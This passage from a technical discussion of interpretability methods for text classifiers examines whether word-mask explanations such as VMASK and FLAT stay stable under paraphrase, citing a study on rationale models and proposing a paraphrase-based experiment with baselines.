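The vocabulary mask would be just as stable if the new word order reversed the meaning. "The sequel is better than the original" and "The original is better than the sequel" contain the same words, so each word gets the same score in both, but the sentences express opposite opinions of the sequel. This stability follows from the design and would hold even if the scores were random, so it isn't evidence that the mask has found the right words.

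It also doesn't show whether the classifier behind the mask treats the two sentences alike. Chen and Ji's CNN responds to runs of three to five words. The active version contains "ruined the film" and the passive one contains "was ruined by", and the two sentences share no run of three words. The CNN could give them different labels, or the same label for different reasons, even though every shared word kept its mask. An LSTM and BERT also use word order. Only a classifier that ignores order, like the toy network that adds up its inputs, would be sure to treat the shared words alike, but it couldn't tell which film was better.

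Testing whether the classifier's reasoning is stable requires explaining the classifier itself, for example with Integrated Gradients. Those explanations would still depend on the mask scores, but also on everything the network does with context.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested L2X, GMASK, VMASK or FLAT on full paraphrases. The nearest evidence for masks that depend on context comes from *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which replaced one word at a time in film reviews. It tested two select-then-predict models, Lei and colleagues' design and one with mask values anywhere from 0 to 1. The replacements were ordinary, such as "narrative" for "story", and were chosen without searching for damaging words. People judged that 91 of the 100 replacements they checked kept the sentiment.

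When a replacement left the prediction unchanged, the selected words still changed in 22.6% of cases for Lei and colleagues' design and 33.5% for the other model. In Lei and colleagues' design, 78.3% of these changes were at the replaced word itself, compared with only 29.6% in the other model. The rest of the other model's changes affected words elsewhere in the sentence, often five or more words away. Graduate students who knew machine learning did no better than chance at matching each selection to its wording.

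A full paraphrase changes many words at once. If four replacements acted independently, the less stable model would change its selection in about 80% of texts. This is a rough guess, because most of the observed changes involved a single word and real paraphrases also change word order.

A proper test would start with reviews that people had paraphrased twice, once changing only the word order and once changing the wording freely. Other people would confirm that both paraphrases expressed the same opinion as strongly as the original, and would link corresponding phrases. The experimenters would train VMASK, FLAT, a classifier without a mask, and a selector that reads the whole text, each with several random seeds. They would compare Integrated Gradients explanations of the originals and paraphrases, using only pairs that the classifier gave the same label with similar confidence, and report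 the importance of unmatched phrases separately.

The results would need two baselines. The first is the similarity between explanations of unrelated reviews with the same label, which is roughly what ESS measures. If a paraphrase's explanation is hardly more similar to the original's than this baseline, the explanation is unstable. The second is the similarity between explanations of the same unaltered review by classifiers that differ only in their random seed. A few reversed comparisons, such as the two sentences about the sequel, would also show whether a classifier with stable explanations distinguishes the sentences' meanings or merely ignores their word order.
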